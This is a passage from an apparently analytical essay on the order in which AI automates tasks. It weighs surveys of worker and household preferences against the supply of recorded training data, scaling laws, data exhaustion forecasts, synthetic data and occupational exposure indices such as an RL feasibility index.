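*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result. The researchers asked 202 American workers about 171 tasks they knew well, using 33 questions about how meaningful each task was, such as whether it served only to satisfy bureaucracy, required new ideas or made people happy. To cover more of the economy, they then had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a worker in each occupation and rate 10,131 tasks.

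Tasks more exposed to AI, such as designing a page layout, scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work. Less exposed tasks, such as counselling a student through personal and academic troubles, scored higher on emotional awareness, contact in person, building relationships and social connection. If this is right, AI is reaching some of the best parts of people's jobs, though the sociable parts are safer.

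The weight this finding deserves depends largely on how exposure was measured. Ranjit and colleagues counted a task as exposed if it ranked in the top quarter on an index built from AI patents. Patents record what firms hope to build and want to own. A firm can patent a system that never works well, and a general chatbot may be good at a task that no patent mentions. The finding therefore reflects what inventors have been trying to automate more than what AI has taken over.

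The simulated workers' ratings, generated by GPT-4o, differed from a real worker's by about 1.1 points on a five-point scale, only slightly more than real workers differed from each other (about 1.0). When Ranjit and colleagues repeated the analysis with human ratings only, six of the seven differences held up. The exception was creativity, the one closest to Maciejewska's complaint. The evidence that workers feel happier and freer doing exposed tasks is therefore better than the evidence that those tasks are more creative. Even for happiness and freedom, though, the study counted differences as small as a tenth of a point.

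This doesn't contradict WORKBank. Ranjit and colleagues asked how a task feels, not whether the worker wants to hand it off, and the two are only loosely related. Someone can enjoy writing reports and still welcome a machine that drafts them. The two studies also used different measures of which tasks AI can do, and either measure could be wrong. Together, they suggest that AI development has depended little on which tasks people like, but neither shows that it has systematically targeted those tasks.

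Developers can also build AI systems that do a task differently from how people want it done. Ranjit and colleagues asked 197 developers what character they would give an AI system for the same tasks. Workers wanted it to be straightforward, while developers intended to make it polite. In the 16 sectors where the groups differed significantly on this, the average gap was 1.6 points out of a possible 4. Both groups agreed that the system should adapt to the individual user.

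More recent interviews found similar preferences. Anthropic (2025) used a version of Claude to interview 1,250 professionals about their work. The main finding was that people want to delegate routine work but keep whatever is central to their professional identity (quoted in Parisi, 2025, *Anthropic Interviewer Explores Claude Users’ Views About AI*). Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* used the same tool to interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. Creative workers in that group felt both limited and threatened by AI, according to The Decoder's *Claude survey new capabilities beat speed as top AI benefit*. Everyone interviewed was already using Claude, so the results leave out people who dislike AI enough to avoid it.

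### What people want done at home

WORKBank and the study by Ranjit and colleagues both leave out housework, which is where the complaint about laundry began. Roboticists have collected the best evidence on it. For a project called *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 1,461 Americans to rate, from 1 to 10, how much they wanted a robot to do various activities for them. The roughly 2,000 activities came from time-use surveys and WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked highest, and recreation such as playing games ranked lowest.

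In at least one case, a survey did set the direction of research. Li and colleagues took the 909 activities that survey respondents most wanted robots to do, added 91 from an earlier project, and built simulated homes, gardens and offices in which robots could practise them. The learning algorithms they tested could not complete any of these activities without a great deal of built-in help.

The less happy people are during an activity, the more they tend to want a robot to do it, while the time it takes makes almost no difference. *Why Automate This?* (Ray, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared the robot ratings with American government surveys of how people spend their days and how they feel during each activity. The desire for a robot had a rank correlation of −0.36 with happiness, 0.30 with physical pain and 0.03 with time spent.

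Cooking takes more time than any other household activity, yet it was the one people least wanted a robot to do. Cleaning the kitchen afterward makes people much less happy than cooking does, and they are keen to hand it over. This difference matters for what engineers should try to automate, because experts have tended to treat the two tasks alike. The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023) reports a study in which AI experts expected robots to be able to do 39% of domestic work by 2033, and it lists cooking alongside shopping and cleaning.

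The evidence is stronger for happiness than for pain. Ray and colleagues tested seven possible explanations in the whole population and in five subgroups, for a total of 42 correlations. Six were statistically significant, compared with about two expected by chance. Happiness accounts for three of the six, and pain for one, which was only narrowly significant. The feelings and the robot ratings came from different people, so the study can't show that the people who hate a chore are the ones who want it automated.

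Men ranked laundry and sewing much higher for automation than women did, although men spend much less time on them. Women ranked repairs, lawn care, and heating and cooling higher than men did, although men do more of this work. Ray and colleagues suggest that people may want "someone or something" to do the jobs they do less of themselves. A high score for laundry may therefore partly reflect the wishes of people who do little of it.

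People who like the idea of a household robot may still not buy one. YouGov's *Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot* polled 1,247 American adults in January 2025 and found that 38% were interested (43% of men and 33% of women). The poll also found that 93% wanted help with cleaning floors, 87% with dishes and 86% with laundry, but these figures presumably refer to the people who already wanted a robot. Only 55% wanted help with looking after children or elderly relatives. Just over half of all adults would pay no more than $1,000 for a robot, while Live Science's *Would you trust a humanoid robot with your household chores?* mentions domestic robots that cost $20,000.

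People may also want to stay in charge of a robot that helps them. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) cites research finding that older adults like the idea of robots doing chores, but not of robots helping with everything, and that people who use a robot to help them eat want control over parts of the process. *PAIR* (2026) asked 129 people what they would request from a robot that could also operate the devices in a smart home. They requested jobs that combined physical work with controlling a device more often than jobs that software could do alone. However, participants had to write their requests around devices from a list, so their answers partly reflect which devices it included.

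### How far to trust what people say

Most respondents in all these surveys have never used the machines they were asked about, and answers to such questions can change quickly. In WORKBank, 28% of workers voiced fears or other negative feelings when asked how they imagined using AI. Of these workers, 45% were concerned that AI isn't accurate or reliable enough, the most common concern, and 23% were concerned about losing their jobs. Much of their reluctance is about the AI of early 2025 and could fade as the technology improves. A worker who has read about layoffs may also hide a wish to automate a task in case an employer acts on it, a risk that Shao and colleagues acknowledge.

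A single task description can also combine work people want to keep with work they would hand off. O\*NET treats creating designs as one task for graphic designers, but it includes both finding the idea and resizing the result for six formats. A designer who rates the whole task at 1 may still be glad to hand off the resizing. The art director who refused AI-made content but accepted help with sorting photographs made a similar distinction. Surveys about smaller pieces of work would probably find more that people want to hand off, even in the arts.

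The surveys are still useful, though the broad preferences they show are more trustworthy than any single score. Cleaning scores highly in surveys by both robotics researchers and pollsters, office workers want to hand off routine record-keeping, and creative workers in both WORKBank and Anthropic's interviews resist losing the creative part of their jobs.

### Whose preference counts?

Deciding whose preferences to measure is harder than measuring them. WORKBank records the preferences of the workers who do each task. An employer might care about what the task costs, and a customer about how quickly and how well it gets done. Ticket agents, for instance, were among the workers least willing to hand over tracing lost baggage, with a score of 1.5. Their passengers may agree because they want to talk to a person, or they may just want their bags back as quickly as possible.

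Ranjit and colleagues observe that managers, vendors and technical teams usually choose which tasks to expose to AI, often under pressure to raise efficiency, and before the workers affected can take part. Most people in WORKBank who welcomed automation said it would free their time for better work, which assumes that they would keep their jobs and have some say over the time saved. A high score for a task therefore does not mean that workers would want it automated if their employer then cut their jobs.

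Paid domestic cleaning shows the conflict clearly. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, has begun hiring out robots that vacuum and wipe down counters in people's homes. Live Science mentions robot cleaners at $30 an hour. Householders who used to scrub the floor themselves would be rid of one of the chores that Americans most want to lose. Those who used to pay a cleaner would compare the robot on price, quality and privacy. The cleaner could lose their living. They may dislike scrubbing floors as much as everyone else does, but a survey that asks only whether someone wants a robot to scrub the floor can't show whether they would also give up the income from doing it.

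The surveys on housework were not designed to capture the views of paid cleaners. Li and colleagues asked people what they wanted robots to do for them. Ray and colleagues excluded paid work from their analysis, but noted that women of colour make up a disproportionate share of professional housekeepers and often do the same chores again at home. A woman in that position could reasonably want a robot to clean her own bathroom but not her client's. In a YouGov poll of the general public, 21% were concerned about potential job losses and 60% about cost.

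The person who does a task seems the best judge of whether it is tedious, but whether to automate it also depends on who gains and who loses. Unpaid chores are the easiest case. People who stop doing their own laundry lose no income and gain time, and much the same is true of filling in their own tax returns. Maciejewska's complaint is strongest for these tasks. In paid work, people who want to hand off tasks need some protection, such as the formal consultation and collective bargaining over AI that Ranjit and colleagues recommend. Without it, a worker who admits to hating part of a job may help make the case for abolishing the job.

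## How do recorded examples make a task automatable?

Recorded examples make a task automatable when producing a similar record completes the task. For example, a language model trained on a million product descriptions can write the new one a shopkeeper needs. A model can also learn from a million settled invoices to mark the next one "paid", but this doesn't send the supplier any money. The order in which AI automates tasks may therefore depend on what people's records contain as well as how many there are.

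### From examples to new work

In pretraining, a model is given a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.3 if it was one tenth. Training lowers the average loss over all the training text.

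A model that predicts text can also write it. It picks a token according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats with the longer passage. Developers usually train the model further on example requests and good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it with more questions. Developers train many image generators by adding random noise to captioned pictures and having the model remove it. The trained model can then produce a new picture from pure noise and a new caption.

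Learning from raw records is fairly recent. A history of training data by GenLaw, a project on generative AI and the law, starts with programs such as the 1966 chatbot ELIZA, which followed hand-written rules. Later models learned from small collections of text in which skilled annotators had marked the grammar. As collections became too large to annotate by hand, larger models turned out to be able to find the patterns without the markings. Developers could then use almost anything people had already put online.

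### How much more data helps

The best-known formula for the effect of data comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They fitted it to the results of more than 400 language models that they had trained at DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training. N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word is not always predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The constants A, B, α and β come from the experiments, and α and β determine how fast the two terms shrink as N and D grow.

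Suppose β is 0.3. Ten times as much data then divides the data term by 10^0.3, which is almost exactly 2. Each halving of the term therefore takes ten times as much data as the one before.

Hoffmann and colleagues studied how best to use a fixed amount of training computation, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D). DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same amount of computation, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests. Developers had been building ever larger models while training them on about the same amount of text, so many of their models had too little data for their size.

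The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a published chart and found that the program searching for the best fit had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

With β at 0.366, ten times the data cuts the data term by 57%. The formula also shows why Chinchilla outperformed Gopher. Gopher's size term is 0.050 and its data term is 0.132, while Chinchilla's are 0.081 and 0.075, so the extra text lowered Chinchilla's predicted loss by more than its smaller size raised it. The corrected constants imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the original ones implied about 70.

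Under this formula, going from 10 billion tokens to 100 billion lowers the loss by 0.26. Going from 1 trillion to 10 trillion takes a hundred times as many new tokens but lowers it by only 0.05. If individual tasks behave the same way, new examples help most with the tasks that have the fewest recorded examples. This is an inference, because the formula describes text in general, not particular tasks. Loss is also an imperfect guide to how well a model does a job, as *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes.

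Researchers have since revised the formula, mainly to deal with shortages of data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that the original formula counts a token the same whether the model is reading it for the first time or the tenth. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds a term for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its examples instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. Under this version, as data becomes more expensive relative to computing, the cheapest plan is to train a smaller model on less data and repeat that data more times. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a way to calculate how many fresh tokens are equivalent to a given number of tokens derived from existing data.

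*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) covers training when one kind of data is scarce and another is plentiful. Most tasks are in this position. There is a great deal of text overall, for example, but perhaps very little about settling insurance claims for damaged boats. The paper reviews research on languages with little written text, which found that good data in another language can partly make up for the shortage. Similarly, a model may learn part of a task from records of something else, which makes it hard to define how much data a task has.

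The exact constants may be unreliable. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling, found that differences in how researchers train models and fit curves can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to replicate them. The broad finding that data and model size should grow at about the same rate is more secure, since other groups have replicated it, according to Besiroglu and colleagues.

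### Why writing and illustration suit this method

A finished article or illustration is usually a computer file that contains everything the reader or viewer gets, and its creator often publishes it. Few other kinds of work leave such complete records where anyone can copy them.

The largest open collection of such records is Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of public web pages. Its crawler collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Much of a web page is code that readers never see, and the extracted text takes up about 7% as much space as the full captures when both are compressed. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that the whole archive still holds about 130 trillion tokens of text, nearly a hundred times what Chinchilla was trained on.

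A model that draws on request has to be trained on images paired with text, so that it can learn which words go with which images. Early systems used about 12,000 photographs of birds and flowers, with descriptions that people had written for the purpose. The dataset in *LAION-5B* has 5.85 billion pairs of images and text, 2.32 billion of them in English. As GenLaw explains, the dataset's makers took the descriptions from alt text, which websites include so that screen readers can describe pictures to people who can't see them.

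Programmers have also supplied a large amount of training data without meaning to. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) assembled more than 900 billion tokens, mostly code from public GitHub projects in 619 programming languages. That total excludes duplicates and code under commercial and some other licences. The collection was still the industry standard in late 2025, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*.

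All of this data is a by-product of people doing something else. Such data also existed for translation, which machines could do usefully before they could draw or hold a conversation. Developers trained early translation systems on United Nations documents and European Parliament transcripts, which officials had already paid translators to put into several languages.

### Records of products and records of processes

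A product record shows the finished work, while a process record shows the steps someone took to produce it. Both vary a great deal between kinds of work.

| Finished work | Record of the product | Record of the process |
|---|---|---|
| Article | The whole text, often public | Drafts and notes, mostly private |
| Illustration | The whole picture, often public and captioned | Sketches and layers, mostly private |
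| Computer program | The code, often public | Saved versions, bug reports and reviews, often public |
| Settled invoice | Amount, dates and status, private | Scattered emails and phone calls, if anyone kept them |
| Folded shirt | Usually none | Usually none |

For articles and illustrations, records of the finished product are enough, even without the process, because the model can deliver the product directly. An image generator that works by removing noise doesn't follow a painter's process, and a customer who wants a poster doesn't care whether the machine sketched it first.

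Suppose a supplier bills a company for twelve chairs, but the warehouse has received only ten. The clerk calls the warehouse, learns that the other two are due on Thursday, and holds the payment until they arrive. The accounts show only an invoice for twelve chairs, paid in full on Friday. A model could train on a million such entries without learning that there was a discrepancy, whom to call about it or why waiting was sensible. A company may therefore have a huge archive of settled invoices but few examples of how its clerks resolved the difficult ones.

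Folding a shirt normally leaves neither kind of record. Even a photograph of the folded shirt would leave out the hand movements that a robot has to make.

Programming is unusual because it leaves plenty of both. GitHub has passed five billion "commits", or saved sets of changes, according to WIPO's *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026). Lozhkov and colleagues also included bug reports and pull requests, which are proposals to change a shared program. A pull request often goes through several rounds of criticism and revision before anyone accepts it. A model can therefore learn from the complaint, the first attempt at a fix, the objection to it and the better version that followed. This may partly explain why AI agents can now do whole programming tasks, but programs are also easy to test, and we can't tell from the records alone how much each advantage contributed.

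The distinction also helps explain when tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can't fully put into words, limits what machines can do. A novelist may not be able to say why one sentence has a better rhythm than another, but a model can learn the rhythm from enough novels because it is there in the sentences. It is equally difficult to explain how hard to tug a collar to flatten it, and the tug isn't visible in the result. Learning from examples gets around tacit knowledge when that knowledge is visible in a recorded product, but otherwise someone has to record the work as it happens.

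Some missing knowledge is easy to put into words. A clerk could explain that a certain supplier always sends the same bill twice in March, but perhaps nobody ever asked. A written note would supply that knowledge, whereas a robot may need a great many demonstrations to learn to fold a shirt.

### Did people record the work they enjoyed?

Dalvi's hypothesis is that people put their passions online. If this is true, human preferences would have a hidden influence on the order in which AI automates work.

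Some training data is writing that people posted or published themselves. GenLaw lists a dataset of 11,000 self-published books and another of stories that Reddit users wrote in response to prompts. In Prospect's *What happens when AI trains itself?* (2023), a blogger reports that 20 years of personal posts ranked 42,458th among the millions of websites in one large training collection and made up 0.0003% of its tokens. Wikipedia, which volunteers write, ranked second.

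Much of the rest came from people at work. Many of the top sites in the same collection belonged to newspapers, whose reporters are paid to write. People who translate parliamentary debates usually do it as a job. One widely used set of employee emails, from the energy company Enron, became public because the American government investigated the company for fraud. People who post questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, are mostly stuck on a problem, though those who answer may enjoy it more.

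Enjoyment also doesn't guarantee a useful record. In the ratings Ray and colleagues analysed, cooking was the household activity Americans least wanted to give to a robot, and people post huge numbers of recipes. But a recipe doesn't record how a cook's hands move, so these posts have done more to help chatbots suggest meals than to help robots cook.

The WORKBank survey of office workers allows a rough test of whether enjoyment produced the data that gave AI its abilities. If it did, AI should be better at the tasks workers want to keep, but experts rated it slightly better at the tasks workers want to hand off. Ranjit and colleagues found that workers feel happier doing exposed tasks, which supports the enjoyment explanation, but their finding is based on patents. Enjoyment therefore probably explains little of the order in which AI automates office work. WORKBank did not cover housework,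 so enjoyment could still explain part of the gap between drawing and laundry. A direct test would count the public records of each of WORKBank's 844 tasks and compare the counts with how much workers said they enjoyed each task.

People seem to publish work because they benefit from an audience more than because they enjoy doing it. Illustrators want clients, newspapers want subscribers, and a parliament has to show voters what it is doing. A company gains nothing from letting strangers read its invoices, and publishing them could reveal what it pays. The need for an audience also explains the dull public records that enjoyment can't. But people often enjoy the kinds of work they are proud to show, and that overlap may be enough to produce Maciejewska's complaint.

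### When public text runs out

The stock of public text is large but limited. In a 2024 revision of their forecast, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web pages indexed by search engines contain about 510 trillion tokens, though the figure could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judge that developers can use between 10 and 40% of web text without making their models much worse. But models can learn more by reading the same text several times, which they assume can increase the stock by up to five times. With both adjustments, they estimate an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens.

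The largest training sets at the time had about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would give 10 × 2.4^4, or about 330 trillion tokens, which is roughly the whole stock. The median forecast is therefore that developers will be using all of it by 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032.

The original 2022 version of this forecast expected high-quality text to run out by 2026. Fortune (2024) attributes the later date in the current version partly to new techniques for getting more out of existing data, including repeated training on the same sources. The cost of running models could bring the date forward, however. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but small models are cheaper to run after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers therefore train small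 models on far more text than this ratio recommends. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using five times the recommended ratio would bring the date forward by about a year.

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* objects to Elon Musk's claim that AI has already exhausted all human data, and to OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's talk of "peak data", because almost all of today's models learned from the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens of private text, but that using it would postpone the shortage by only a year and a half and would seriously violate people's privacy. Private data may matter much more for a particular task. A company's records of disputed invoices would add almost nothing to the world's supply of text, but they could be most of what exists on how to settle such disputes.

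Hiring people to write more would be far too expensive as a general solution. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, which is within a factor of two of the amount in Common Crawl, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Villalobos and colleagues think paying for text could still be worthwhile on a small scale, for certain types of data.

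To get more training data, AI companies have been buying rare books, scanning them and destroying the physical copies, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books, Ingesting Their Contents to Train Models*. The data shortage is also worse in some languages than in others. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

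Some owners of text are closing their sites to AI companies. The New York Times changed its terms of service to forbid training on its articles, Reddit changed its terms partly because AI companies were copying its forums, and Common Crawl now publishes a list of legal requests to leave sites out of its crawl. An article in The Atlantic accused Common Crawl of lying to publishers about its activities, which the organisation called untrue, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. Common Crawl's monthly crawl shrank from 2.61 billion pages in October 2025 to 2.16 billion a year later. This is weak evidence that the web is closing, because the size of a crawl also depends on how Common Crawl runs it.

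AI can also reduce the supply of recorded examples by replacing the activity that produced them. Programmers who ask a chatbot no longer post their questions where others can read the answers. New questions on Stack Overflow fell from more than 200,000 a month to under 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, according to *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The article also gives 200,000 as the figure for the site's 2014 peak, so part of the fall may have come earlier. It cites a study of 24,304 active contributors, which found that the most skilled and respected were the most likely to leave.

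A shortage of public text would slow progress in general, but it probably wouldn't much change the order in which AI takes over tasks. Models already have so many examples of ordinary prose that another trillion tokens would add little, and tasks that people rarely write about never benefited much from web text.

### What synthetic data can replace

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. Models can generate plenty of it. OpenAI's were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But a model trained on such text can also learn its errors, and repeated rounds of this training can make its output increasingly uniform and unrealistic.

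Mixing human and synthetic text reduces the problem. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that careful training on a model's own output can even improve it beyond what well-tuned training on the same limited data achieves. Training on reworded web pages can also replace repeated training on the originals. Both techniques get more out of what people have already recorded.

Synthetic data works best where a program can check it. In mathematics, programming and games, a system can generate many attempts, discard the wrong ones and learn from the rest, so it depends much less on human examples. Prose is harder to check, but people have already written a great deal of it.

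Missing process records are harder to replace. A model could invent a million disputes about undelivered chairs, each with a sensible phone call to the warehouse, and another model might learn something useful from them. But these examples would draw only on what the first model had learned from public text. They would leave out which warehouse manager answers the phone and which suppliers the company trusts enough to pay early. To learn that, a machine needs access to the people who do the work, or to their records of it.

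## Do studies of task exposure point to data?

Studies of task exposure give the data explanation limited support. They mostly agree that today's AI suits computer work better than manual work, and computer work also leaves more records. But few of the researchers tried to measure those records. One recent study suggests that existing data may matter less in future, as developers train models by scoring their attempts at tasks. Payroll and tax preparation then become better candidates for automation than writing, which is closer to the order people say they want.

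### How an exposure index is built

To build an exposure index, researchers usually take the tasks in O\*NET, have people or a language model score each one, and average the scores within each occupation. For example, O\*NET lists "Monitor system operation to detect potential problems" as a task for computer systems engineers. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, had raters decide whether a language model would at least halve the time such a task takes a person, without making the result worse. Each task got one of three labels:

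- E0: a language model would not save that much time.
- E1: a language model would do so on its own.
- E2: a language model would do so only with extra software built around it.

A chatbot can't watch a live computer system, but software that fed it the system's logs might let it do so. A rater would therefore probably choose E2. Eloundou and colleagues then turned the labels into numbers in three ways:

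| Label | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose an engineer had four equally important tasks, labelled E0, E1, E2 and E2. The job would score 0.25 on α, 0.5 on β and 0.75 on γ. The α measure covers what a chatbot can do unaided, and γ covers what it could do once other firms had built all the necessary tools. Most later research uses β, the compromise between them.

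Eloundou and colleagues collected labels for 19,265 tasks from people and from OpenAI's GPT-4. They estimated that a language model alone could greatly speed up about 15% of American workers' tasks, and that extra software would raise this to between 47 and 56%. Most of the exposure they estimated therefore depended on software that did not yet exist.

Occupations that rely on writing or programming were more exposed, as the data explanation predicts, since prose and code are unusually well recorded. But the raters judged only whether a model could save time, not why, so we can't tell from their scores whether the exposure comes from the supply of examples or from the other advantages of working on a screen. Occupations that rely on science and critical thinking were less exposed, even though scientists publish an enormous number of papers. That result is a poor guide to the present, because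 the models of early 2023 were much weaker at reasoning than today's.

The index also can't explain why AI has been slow to do laundry. Epoch AI points out in a review of these methods that physical skills were unexposed by definition. Eloundou and colleagues were measuring which tasks language models could affect, so they had no reason to count robots.

A list of tasks may also leave out much of the work. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis would largely fail if occupations can't be broken down into tasks. For instance, a clerk's entry might include checking invoices but omit knowing whom to call when two chairs are missing.

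### What earlier indices assumed

Economists had been ranking occupations this way for a decade before ChatGPT, and each index depended on a different idea of what stops a machine from doing a job.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that certain human skills were bottlenecks to automation. They had experts in machine learning label 70 occupations as automatable or not, then fitted a statistical model that predicted the labels from nine O\*NET ratings, including originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. They applied the model to 702 occupations and classed about half of American employment as at high risk of automation. They assumed that creativity protected jobs from automation, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider doubtful now that AI generates text and images.

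Michael Webb used a program to extract verb-noun pairs from the titles of AI patents and search for similar pairs in O\*NET's tasks. This method depends on inventors patenting the systems that will later do the work. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, note that it gives more weight to inventions involving hardware, which firms are likely to patent, than to what a general chatbot can do. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combines exposure scores from several sources into one corrected measure. Scores from GPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 have a correlation of 0.96 with that measure, compared with 0.07 for Webb's. This is another reason to doubt Ranjit and colleagues' finding about enjoyable tasks, which also relied on patents.

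Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started from ten uses of AI that were improving quickly, such as translation and image recognition. They asked 2,000 online workers which of 52 human abilities each use of AI could help with, and scored occupations by the abilities they need. Their method treats a job as a collection of abilities, regardless of what the worker does with them.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock came closest to testing the role of data. They had online workers rate about 2,000 work activities on 23 questions about their suitability for machine learning, one of which was about the availability of data. All 23 counted equally, so data made up about 4% of the score. Concierges and morticians were among the occupations rated most suitable. Scores also varied little across occupations, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5.

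These indices differ so much that they can't all be measuring the same thing. The two most similar AI indices that Epoch AI compared were Felten's and the 23-question rubric, and one explained only 8% of the variation in the other.

### Scoring whether a model could practise

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) consider what AI could learn rather than what it can already do. Their RL Feasibility Index estimates how easily a developer could build an environment for training a model on each task by reinforcement learning (RL). They had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, score 17,951 tasks from 894 occupations.

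The model first applies a "physical gate". A task that needs a body, such as scrubbing a floor, fails the gate and scores 0. The model then rates every other task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

| Dimension | What a high score means | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 5.2 |
| Simulability | A computer can copy the setting cheaply | 5.6 |
| Observability | The necessary information is available in digital form | 5.8 |
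| Variability | One instance of the task is much like the next | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task takes few dependent decisions | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Frequent, specific signals show how the work is going | 5.9 |
| Tool access | A program can operate the tools directly | 6.6 |
| Output | The task leaves something concrete to grade | 6.6 |

If S is a task's average across the eight dimensions, its score is

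RL = 100 × (S − 1) / 9

so a task with all ones scores 0 and a task with all tens scores 100. Suppose the model gave the engineer's monitoring task 7, 8, 7, 5, 6, 8, 8 and 5. The average would be 6.75 and the score about 64. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by how important O\*NET says each one is.

The model's input includes the occupation as well as the task, because the same words can describe very different work. Drafting letters is mostly routine for a legal secretary, while a chief executive's letters may carry high stakes and follow no template.

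The highest-scoring occupations were clerical. Data entry keyers scored 76, proofreaders and payroll clerks about 75, tax preparers 71, and insurance claims clerks 70. Among broad groups, computing and mathematical occupations averaged 56, office and administrative support 53, and construction 8.

Dishwashers, housekeeping cleaners and stonemasons were among the 47 occupations that scored 0, and 43.9% of all tasks failed the gate. But dishwashers scored 0 by assumption, because Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink considered only software training environments for models that work in software, which excluded robots. Robots can practise in simulation too, as they do in the virtual homes of BEHAVIOR-1K.

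### Why clerks move up and writers move down

Across all tasks, occupations' RL scores have a correlation of 0.91 with Eloundou's β, in large part because physical work scores low on both. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink kept only the tasks that pass the gate, the correlation fell to 0.38. This means β accounts for about 83% of the variation in RL scores when physical work is included, but only about 14% when the comparison is limited to desk work.

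The result depends on which version of Eloundou's index is used:

| Measure | Correlation with RL score, all tasks | Tasks that pass the gate |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| β | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| γ | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| β, scored by people | 0.85 | −0.10 |

The near-zero figure for γ deserves less weight than the α figure, because more than a third of the occupations reach the maximum γ once physical tasks are removed, and γ then hardly separates them. The α figure barely falls, so the desk work that GPT-4 rated as doable by a chatbot unaided is also, to a moderate degree, work that a model could practise. The disagreement is mostly about tasks that need extra software.

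Among desk jobs, editing and writing have above-average exposure to language models but score below average on how easily AI can practise the work. A language model saves a writer time, but it is hard to build a program that can tell a good essay from a mediocre one. Payroll calculations are easier to practise because each answer is either right or wrong, and a computer can generate thousands of imaginary employees to practise on.

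Proofreaders and editors work on the same kind of text and probably leave similar records. Yet proofreaders have the second-highest RL score of any occupation, while editors score in the lower half of desk jobs. The obvious difference is that a misspelling is much easier to check than a dull opening. If the index is right, the supply of recorded examples can't explain why proofreading would be easier to automate by practice than editing.

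Practice could therefore change the order of automation. Models trained mainly on existing text became good at prose before they could handle a company's accounts. Training on scored attempts should bring the fastest improvement in work with clear answers, much of which is clerical. Some of this clerical work, such as correcting payroll errors and preparing tax returns, is also work people want automated. The index gives no reason to expect similar progress on laundry.

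The scoring instructions tell Gemini to assume that the model has learned language, code and general knowledge before it starts practising. The index therefore estimates what practice could add to pretraining. It can show that practice favours different tasks from pretraining, but not that a model could do without pretraining.

The index also doesn't match what AI has done so far. It ranks payroll clerks above writers, yet copywriting is one of the clearest cases of AI replacing people, and most clerical workers still have AI only as an assistant. Practice became a major part of training more recently than pretraining on web text, so perhaps it hasn't had time to change the order. Or perhaps the index leaves out something that makes office work hard, such as information that never reaches a computer. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink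 say that whether anyone automates a high-scoring task also depends on wages, law and the cost of building the environment, and that they haven't yet tested the index against actual adoption.

Another weakness is that the formula averages the eight dimensions, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. A task that nobody could verify, with a 1 for verification and 10 for everything else, would score 87.5, more than any occupation in the ranking. Such cases should be rare because most of the dimensions rise and fall together. But a model can't learn much from practice without a reliable score for its attempts, however easy the task is to simulate. Multiplying the dimensions, or using the lowest one, would represent this better.

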